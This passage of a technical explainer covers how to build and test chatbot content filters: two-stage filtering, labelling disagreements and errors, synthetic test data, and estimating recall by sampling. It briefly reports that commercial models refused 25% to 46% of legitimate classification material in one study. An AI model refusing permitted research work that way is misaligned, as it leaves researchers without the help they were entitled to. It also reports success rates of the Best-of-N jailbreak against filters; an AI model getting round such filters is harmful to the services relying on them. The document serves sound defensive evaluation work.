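A first-stage filter should have very high recall, but its false alarms matter much less than a stand-alone filter's because the second stage can clear them. FLAME's thorough pruning is therefore a disadvantage in a first stage. Developers who plan to add a guard model as the second stage could keep useful phrases that occasionally appear in harmless messages.

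The list in *Deep Ignorance* suits this purpose well, with a recall of 98% and low precision. The researchers trained two versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on filtered data. For one, they removed every document the list flagged. For the other, they did the same in the main phase of training, but in the final phase they removed a flagged document only if the classifier flagged it too. This reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

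They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that could be misused. Random guessing would score 25%. The last column covers the harder questions, which a model can't easily answer from the options alone.

| Training data | All questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| List only | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| List, with the classifier in the final phase | 41.2% | 33.9% |

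Keeping nearly half of the flagged documents made little difference to how much dangerous knowledge the model learned. The two filtered models' scores differ by about one percentage point in each column, but in opposite directions, so the documents the classifier put back were mostly harmless for this purpose. The list-only approach reduced general ability slightly more, though by less than one percentage point on average.

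The researchers also tried using both stages throughout training, and filtering then took a total of 0.83% of the computation for training. Checking the flagged documents in the main phase accounted for about 0.2%. Without the list, the classifier would have had to process more than ten times as many documents, which would have taken about 2.6% if they were equally long. Using 2.6% is manageable for a one-off job, but a similar reduction would matter more for a chatbot that has to check every message as it arrives.

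CLARITY's developers plan a two-stage system for emergencies, with a classifier rather than a list as the first stage. They would lower the detector's threshold from 0.11 to 0.05 to catch more real emergencies, then have a language model judge each flagged chat three times. The alarm would go off if at least two of the three verdicts were "emergency". If each verdict is "emergency" with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a flagged chat sets off the alarm is 3p² − 2p³. That is 97% for a clear emergency with p = 0.9, and 10% for a harmless chat with p = 0.2. But three verdicts from the same model on the same chat are hardly independent, because a model that misunderstands a symptom once will probably do so again.

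The existing detector combines words and a language model in a different way. Its classifier weighs critical words as evidence along with everything else, so they don't trigger an alarm by themselves. A moderator could use its blacklist the same way, so that "overdose" would count against a message without automatically blocking it. The developer could then adjust a threshold, but would lose the guarantee that a listed phrase always triggers a block. Shaposhnikov and colleagues don't report how the detector performs without the word markers, so it is unclear how much they contribute.

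### FLAME and GigaChat's own moderation

Bakulin and colleagues tested FLAME, GigaChat's own moderation, and the two combined against the Best-of-N attack. The combination resisted attacks slightly better than FLAME alone, but they call the difference insignificant in absolute terms.

That isn't strong evidence against combining filters, because with FLAME alone, attacks on GigaChat succeeded for only about 6 of 159 requests. A second filter that stopped half of those would have lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points. A second filter might have helped much more on Claude, where nearly half of the requests succeeded despite FLAME.

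Their stronger objection is that combining the two systems could cause more false alarms. If GigaChat's moderation wrongly blocked 1.38% of harmless messages, as FLAME does, and its errors were independent of FLAME's, the two together would wrongly block about 2.7%. The chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation with five checks would rise from 6.7% to 13%. Bakulin and colleagues conclude that a single, simple filter may work better in practice than several layers. They don't report GigaChat's false-positive rate or how often the two systems wrongly block the same messages, so the size of the problem is unknown.

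The objection also applies only when either filter can block a message on its own. A guard model that reviews only the messages FLAME flags can't add false alarms, and it might remove many of the existing ones. Running one on the roughly 4,560 messages that FLAME flagged in its test would show how many of the 58 false alarms it clears and how many of the 4,505 correct flags it overturns.

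## Why is it hard to test a filter on sensitive subjects?

To test a filter, a developer needs messages like those the service will handle and a correct label for each one. Both are hard to get for sensitive subjects, because people disagree about which messages are prohibited, and the clearly prohibited ones tend to be private or rare.

### Three meanings of "prohibited"

A test might define the messages a filter should catch as those that mention a banned subject, those that ask for something outside the service's purpose, or those that are harmful. The filter's score can change greatly depending on which definition the test uses.

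In an invented example, the developers of a medical AI assistant use a blacklist to ban politics, and they test it on 1,000 messages. Of these, 100 ask for something political, including 10 that are threats against a politician. Another 60 mention politics only while describing a health problem, such as a headache that began with the election. The blacklist flags 90 of the 100 political requests (including 9 of the 10 threats), 50 of the 60 health messages and 10 of the other 840.

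| What counts as prohibited | Prohibited messages | Hits | Misses | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of politics | 160 | 140 | 20 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Political requests | 100 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 0.72 |
| Threats | 10 | 9 | 1 | 141 | 0.11 |

In every row, the list flags the same 150 messages and has a recall of about 90%. A developer who wants to keep the assistant on topic needs the second row's labels, but annotators asked only whether a message is political would probably produce the first row's. Without the developers' labelling instructions, readers can't tell which row is closest to FLAME's and CLARITY's tests.

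Labels can also describe the prompt when the filter being tested checks the reply. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, sent 6,000 prompts to seven language models and had another model judge whether each reply went along with a malicious request. The prompts' existing labels matched these judgements in only 50.5% of 41,944 cases, mostly because the models answered malicious prompts safely. Part of the gap arose because two of the four prompt collections labelled attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, which need not be harmful. Even so, a test that used the prompts' labels would penalise an output filter for letting refusals through.

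### Getting annotators to agree

Two annotators checked 1,050 of these prompts and replies by hand. One marked 161 replies as harmful and the other marked 103. They agreed on 92.6% of the cases, but these figures imply that only 93 replies were marked as harmful by both. A filter that copied the first annotator exactly would therefore have an F1 score of 2 × 93 / (161 + 103), or 0.70, by the second annotator's labels. An F1 score of 0.95 on such a test would mostly show that the filter had learned one annotator's judgement.

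More detailed instructions can help a lot. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, gave each group different instructions, and had them label 200 tweets from Davidson's collection as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
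| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive labelling, which records what people believe, from prescriptive labelling, which requires everyone to apply the same rule. The prescriptive approach suits a filter that enforces a policy. But in their experiment, annotators given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than annotators giving their personal views, so an instruction like "label anything political" is unlikely to produce consistent labels. Agreement also doesn't show that the guidelines are right, since people can apply a bad rule consistently. Written guidelines at least let outsiders see the rule and object to it.

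Guidelines usually need revising once people try to use them. For *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) asked two oncologists to grade 200 search queries, some real and some synthetic, in the style of visitors to a Czech cancer centre's website. The oncologists disagreed about how sensitive the topic was in 101 queries. In 100 of these, they disagreed about whether an urgent physical symptom makes a topic highly sensitive, and adding one rule settled all 100. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item. This would make such patterns easier to find and let a developer who changed a guideline relabel only the messages it affects.

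Dropping disputed messages from a test can remove many of the prohibited ones. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 pairs of prompts and replies. A further annotator judged 57 of the 143 (40%) harmful, compared with 17.5% of the undisputed pairs. Leaving out the disputed pairs would therefore remove nearly half of the harmful ones, and probably the subtler half. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for South-East Asian languages and cultures, found less agreement on replies than on prompts, which matters for a filter that checks output.

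The result can depend on who labels which message, even when everyone labels honestly. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) took existing safety judgements by 104 people, chose three for each of 104 chatbot conversations, and trained a model on these labels. The model flagged 72% of new conversations as unsafe when they used people's past judgements to pick those likely to object to each conversation, and 16% when the assignment ignored past judgements. Everyone did the same amount of work in both cases. With a different split of the same data, the change was only from 0% to 5%, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. The experiment varied training labels, but test labels could shift in the same way. Random assignment prevents deliberate steering, but with three people per message, the labels still depend partly on who happens to be chosen.

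### Mistakes in the labels

Some benchmark labels are wrong, and correcting them can raise a filter's score considerably. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Three people with master's degrees in science or engineering relabelled a sample of the cases in which the model's verdict differed from the benchmark's label. The table shows F1 scores with the original and corrected labels.

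| Task | GuardReasoner 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful prompts | 0.81 → 0.90 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| Detecting harmful replies | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.65 → 0.67 |
| Detecting refusals | 0.90 → 0.96 | 0.56 → 0.61 |

The corrections raised GuardReasoner's average score over the three tasks from 0.84 to 0.91. They also reversed the ranking on one set of prompts from OpenAI, where Llama Guard led by 0.80 to 0.72 before the corrections and GuardReasoner led by 0.83 to 0.78 after them.

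Many of the original labels were probably wrong, but this procedure favours GuardReasoner. The annotators rechecked only the labels that differed from its output, so they missed any wrong label that matched it. They also read GuardReasoner's explanations while deciding.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the filter classifies 25 of those 50 messages correctly. It also classifies 855 of the other 950 correctly, so its true accuracy is 88%. Its accuracy by the original labels is also 88%, because 25 correct classifications count as errors and 25 wrong ones count as correct. If annotators recheck only the apparent errors, they fix 25 labels and the filter's measured accuracy rises to 90.5%. If they recheck everything, they also fix the 25 wrong labels that matched the filter's mistakes, and its measured accuracy returns to 88%.

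*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that correcting the labels in image-recognition tests raised accuracy much more when the wrong original labels still earned credit. Adding the correct answers while still accepting the wrong original ones raised the best model's accuracy by 8 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. In a comparison that also withdrew credit for the wrong labels, the same model gained only 1 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, because 26% of the answers first marked wrong became right and 13% of those first marked right became wrong.

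It is also hard to tell a labelling mistake from a difference of opinion. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected new human labels for 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for guard models. The new labels matched the old ones only 72% of the time. The researchers had chosen prompts that a classifier was unsure about, so the mismatch is probably much smaller in the dataset as a whole. The new annotators also agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.55).

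The fairest remedy is to recheck a random sample of all the test messages without showing annotators the filter's verdict. Developers can also test how much the remaining labeling mistakes matter. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) describes 1,000 simulations that randomly changed labels as often as judges had disagreed, and the ranking of the language models barely changed. The paper acknowledges that this test only covers random errors. It wouldn't show, for example, whether annotators were consistently marking every mention of alcohol as prohibited.

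### Private conversations

Outsiders can't check CLARITY's labels because they can't see the messages. Shaposhnikov and colleagues write that no public dataset covers all four of the system's main tasks (triage, choosing a specialist, detecting emergencies and filtering unsafe content). Some of the software is also under a non-disclosure agreement. They therefore compared CLARITY with other systems by listing features, not by running them on the same conversations.

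One planned substitute for shared data is a published protocol with task definitions, labelling guidelines and scoring programs. Any hospital could run the same test on its own records without releasing them. This seems a sensible compromise, but scores from different hospitals still wouldn't be directly comparable, because their patients write different messages. For a fair comparison, one hospital would have to run several filters on the same records.

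Security is another reason for secrecy. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system that keeps AI agents to their permitted tasks, released a test set with synthetic examples but withheld the system's exact production instructions. A blacklist's owner has a similar reason to keep it secret, since anyone who has the list can avoid its words.

*CorrectGuard* (2026) partly helps when few people are allowed to read the messages. It trains a second model to estimate how likely a guardrail's decision is to be correct. When the researchers sorted decisions into five groups by this estimate, the groups with higher estimates contained more correct decisions. A hospital could use these estimates to choose which messages its authorised staff read first. The estimates can't replace human labels, because someone has to check that they are accurate for that hospital's patients.

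Even a developer who is allowed to read the messages can have trouble getting a commercial model to process them. In GuardReasoner's tests, GPT-4 refused 25% of the material on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 46%. The researchers counted each refusal as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal", depending on the task, so the scores partly measured how often the models refused. These models are old, and current ones may behave differently. *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (Wen, Crowe and colleagues, 2024) avoided much of this problem by first removing messages that might break the law or an AI company's usage rules, but those are the messages on which a filter for sensitive topics most needs testing.

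### Test messages written by a language model

When real messages are private or scarce, developers often have a language model write the test messages. This can inflate recall if the same model also supplied the blacklist's phrases.

The oncology study shows that generated messages can distort a test even without a word list. Řeháček and colleagues used a language model to pick out 10,128 of 79,658 real queries as possibly urgent or sensitive. Only 28 of these were medical emergencies, and two expressed suicidal intent. The researchers therefore filled the gaps with generated queries, which made up 110 of the 200 that the oncologists graded.

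The researchers then measured how well several filters matched the oncologists, using a version of kappa that penalises large errors more. Language models scored 0.94 to 0.99 on the generated queries but only 0.64 to 0.89 on the real ones. A much simpler classifier scored about the same on both. For medical urgency, it roughly matched one of the language models on real queries (0.65 to 0.64), although the language model scored far higher on generated ones. Part of the difference may come from the mix of cases, since many generated queries were about obvious emergencies.

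Wen and colleagues' first test was more circular. They had GPT-4 write conversations between a student and a friend, selected 200 of the messages and asked several language models which were sensitive. A later version of GPT-4 was right 99% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus made no mistakes.

Their main test used 1,000 messages written by people, and GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.99. This test was also easy, because the sensitive messages came from counselling websites and the harmless ones from everyday chats labelled "Happy". A filter could do well by recognising which source a message came from. The counselling messages were also generally longer, and Wen and colleagues told the models to count any sentence of more than 30 words as sensitive. One of GPT-4's few errors was to flag a message in which a former high-school quarterback described his position as "high stress". A harder test, with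 many harmless messages like this, would show much better whether a filter reacts to a subject or just to its vocabulary.

Generated messages are still good for checking coverage, for example whether a list has any entries for esotericism. They are less suitable for estimating how often the filter will be right in live use. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared generated questions with students' real ones for a system that answers from documents. The three most common types made up 59% of the real questions but only 37% of the generated ones. Generated sets also tend to omit questions that the system can't answer, so nobody tests whether it declines them.

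A developer can reduce the circularity by using a different language model for the test, or by asking people who haven't seen the list to write messages. Řeháček and colleagues used different model families to write the training queries and to select the test queries, and didn't split clusters of related queries between the two sets. Reporting recall separately for real and generated messages also lets readers see how much the source affects the result.

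A good test set can also become circular if a developer keeps updating the blacklist with phrases it missed in that set. Řeháček and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem. For each scale, they tried 13 configurations of their simple classifier and reported the best one's score on the same queries they used to choose it. The usual solution is to keep one set of queries for improving the filter and another for the final score.

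### Finding enough prohibited messages

Prohibited replies are rare even when the prompts are malicious. More than half of Mishra and colleagues' prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.7% of the replies were harmful. The share is usually lower in ordinary use. If 1% of messages are prohibited, a developer who wants 500 of them to test a filter has to read about 50,000 random messages. At half a minute each, that takes more than 400 hours.

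Reading only the messages the filter flags is much quicker than reading every message, and it gives a good estimate of precision. It can't measure recall, because the messages the filter missed are among those it let through.

The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that platforms should report both precision and recall, because a single summary such as F1 doesn't show whether a platform blocks too much or too little. To estimate recall with less work, they recommend stratified sampling, which means dividing the messages into groups, reading a different share of each group, and weighting the results by group size.

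With two groups, flagged and passed, the estimate is

recall = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of flagged and passed messages, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each sample that turn out to be prohibited.

Suppose a service has 100,000 messages, of which 1% are prohibited, and uses a filter with FLAME's error rates. The filter flags about 2,275 messages and passes 97,725. The developers read 500 of the flagged messages and find that 200 are prohibited, so they estimate that p₁, the prohibited share of flagged messages, is 40% and that the filter has caught 910 prohibited messages. They also read 2,000 of the passed messages. The filter has missed about 91 prohibited messages, and this sample should contain about two of them.

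| Prohibited messages found in the 2,000 | Estimated misses in total | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 49 | 95% |
| 2 | 98 | 90% |
| 4 | 195 | 82% |

Each prohibited message in the second sample represents 49 in the full set, so the estimate depends heavily on luck. If the developers find two, a 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 12 to 353, or a recall of 72% to 99%. They also have about a 16% chance of finding none and concluding that the filter is perfect. Reading 20,000 of the messages that the filter passed would narrow the recall interval to about 86% to 94%, but take ten times as long.

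Wei and colleagues use a trained classifier to make the sampling more efficient. In the example, a guard model could score the passed messages and put the 2,000 most suspicious ones in a separate group. Suppose this group contains 70 of the 91 misses. If the developers read 500 messages from it and 1,500 from the rest, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 66 to 39. A simple random sample of the passed messages would have to be almost three times as large to be as precise. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 21 misses outside the group, which make up fewer than one in 4,500 of the messages there.

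When prohibited messages are rare, even a low rate of labelling mistakes can make a filter's measured recall much too low. Suppose annotators label 10,000 messages, 100 of them prohibited, and mislabel 1% of each kind. They mark 99 harmless messages as prohibited and one prohibited message as harmless, so half of the 198 messages they label prohibited are harmless. A filter with FLAME's error rates would flag only about 91 of the 198, so its measured recall would be 46% instead of 91%. A second person can recheck those 198 messages in an afternoon.

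### Expert labellers and changing use

Different subjects need different annotators. Doctors may be no better than anyone else at recognising extremist slogans or teenagers' slang for drugs. Personal experience also matters. In *DisaBench*, each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to categories connected with their own disability.

Experts also disagree with each other. On real queries, the two oncologists' kappa was 0.96 for psychological urgency but 0.78 for medical urgency, even though medical urgency was closer to their speciality. The best language model's kappa with their agreed grades for medical urgency was 0.73. A model is unlikely to match experts much more closely than they match each other. Since experts' time is expensive, a developer could have them write the guidelines and settle disputes, while trained annotators label the easier messages.

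Test results go out of date as patients' vocabulary and the language model change, even if people labeled the messages carefully. Updating the filter may also be slow, because Shaposhnikov and colleagues report that medical AI systems must pass strict validation before their algorithms change. If that applies to word lists, approving a new phrase could take much longer than adding it.

The share of live messages that the filter flags is easy to monitor but is a weak sign of whether the filter has begun to miss more prohibited messages. Suppose a service handles 10,000 messages a week, 100 of them prohibited. With FLAME's rates, the filter would flag about 228. If new slang cut its recall from 91% to 60%, it would still flag about 197. Chance alone often moves the weekly count by 15, and a slight fall in the number of prohibited messages would also lower it. Developers therefore need to read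 a fresh sample of passed messages periodically, and certainly after changing the language model.

### What a useful report contains

A developer who reports a filter's performance should include the following:

- Recall and the false-positive rate for each banned subject, with intervals. If a list catches 18 of 20 extremist messages, its recall is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With 180 of 200, it runs from about 85% to 94%.
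- Precision at the base rate expected in live use, or at several plausible base rates if nobody knows the true one.
- The false-positive rate on harmless messages that share the banned vocabulary, such as patients' questions about alcohol. China's standard similarly tests refusals with acceptable questions on sensitive subjects.
- The share of conversations with at least one false alarm, and the number of false alarms in each of those conversations.
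- The origin of the test messages, including when people wrote them, which language model generated any synthetic ones, and whether the developers also used them to build the list.
- The labelling guidelines, the annotators' expertise, and how often they agreed before settling their disputes.

None of this requires publishing a patient's messages.
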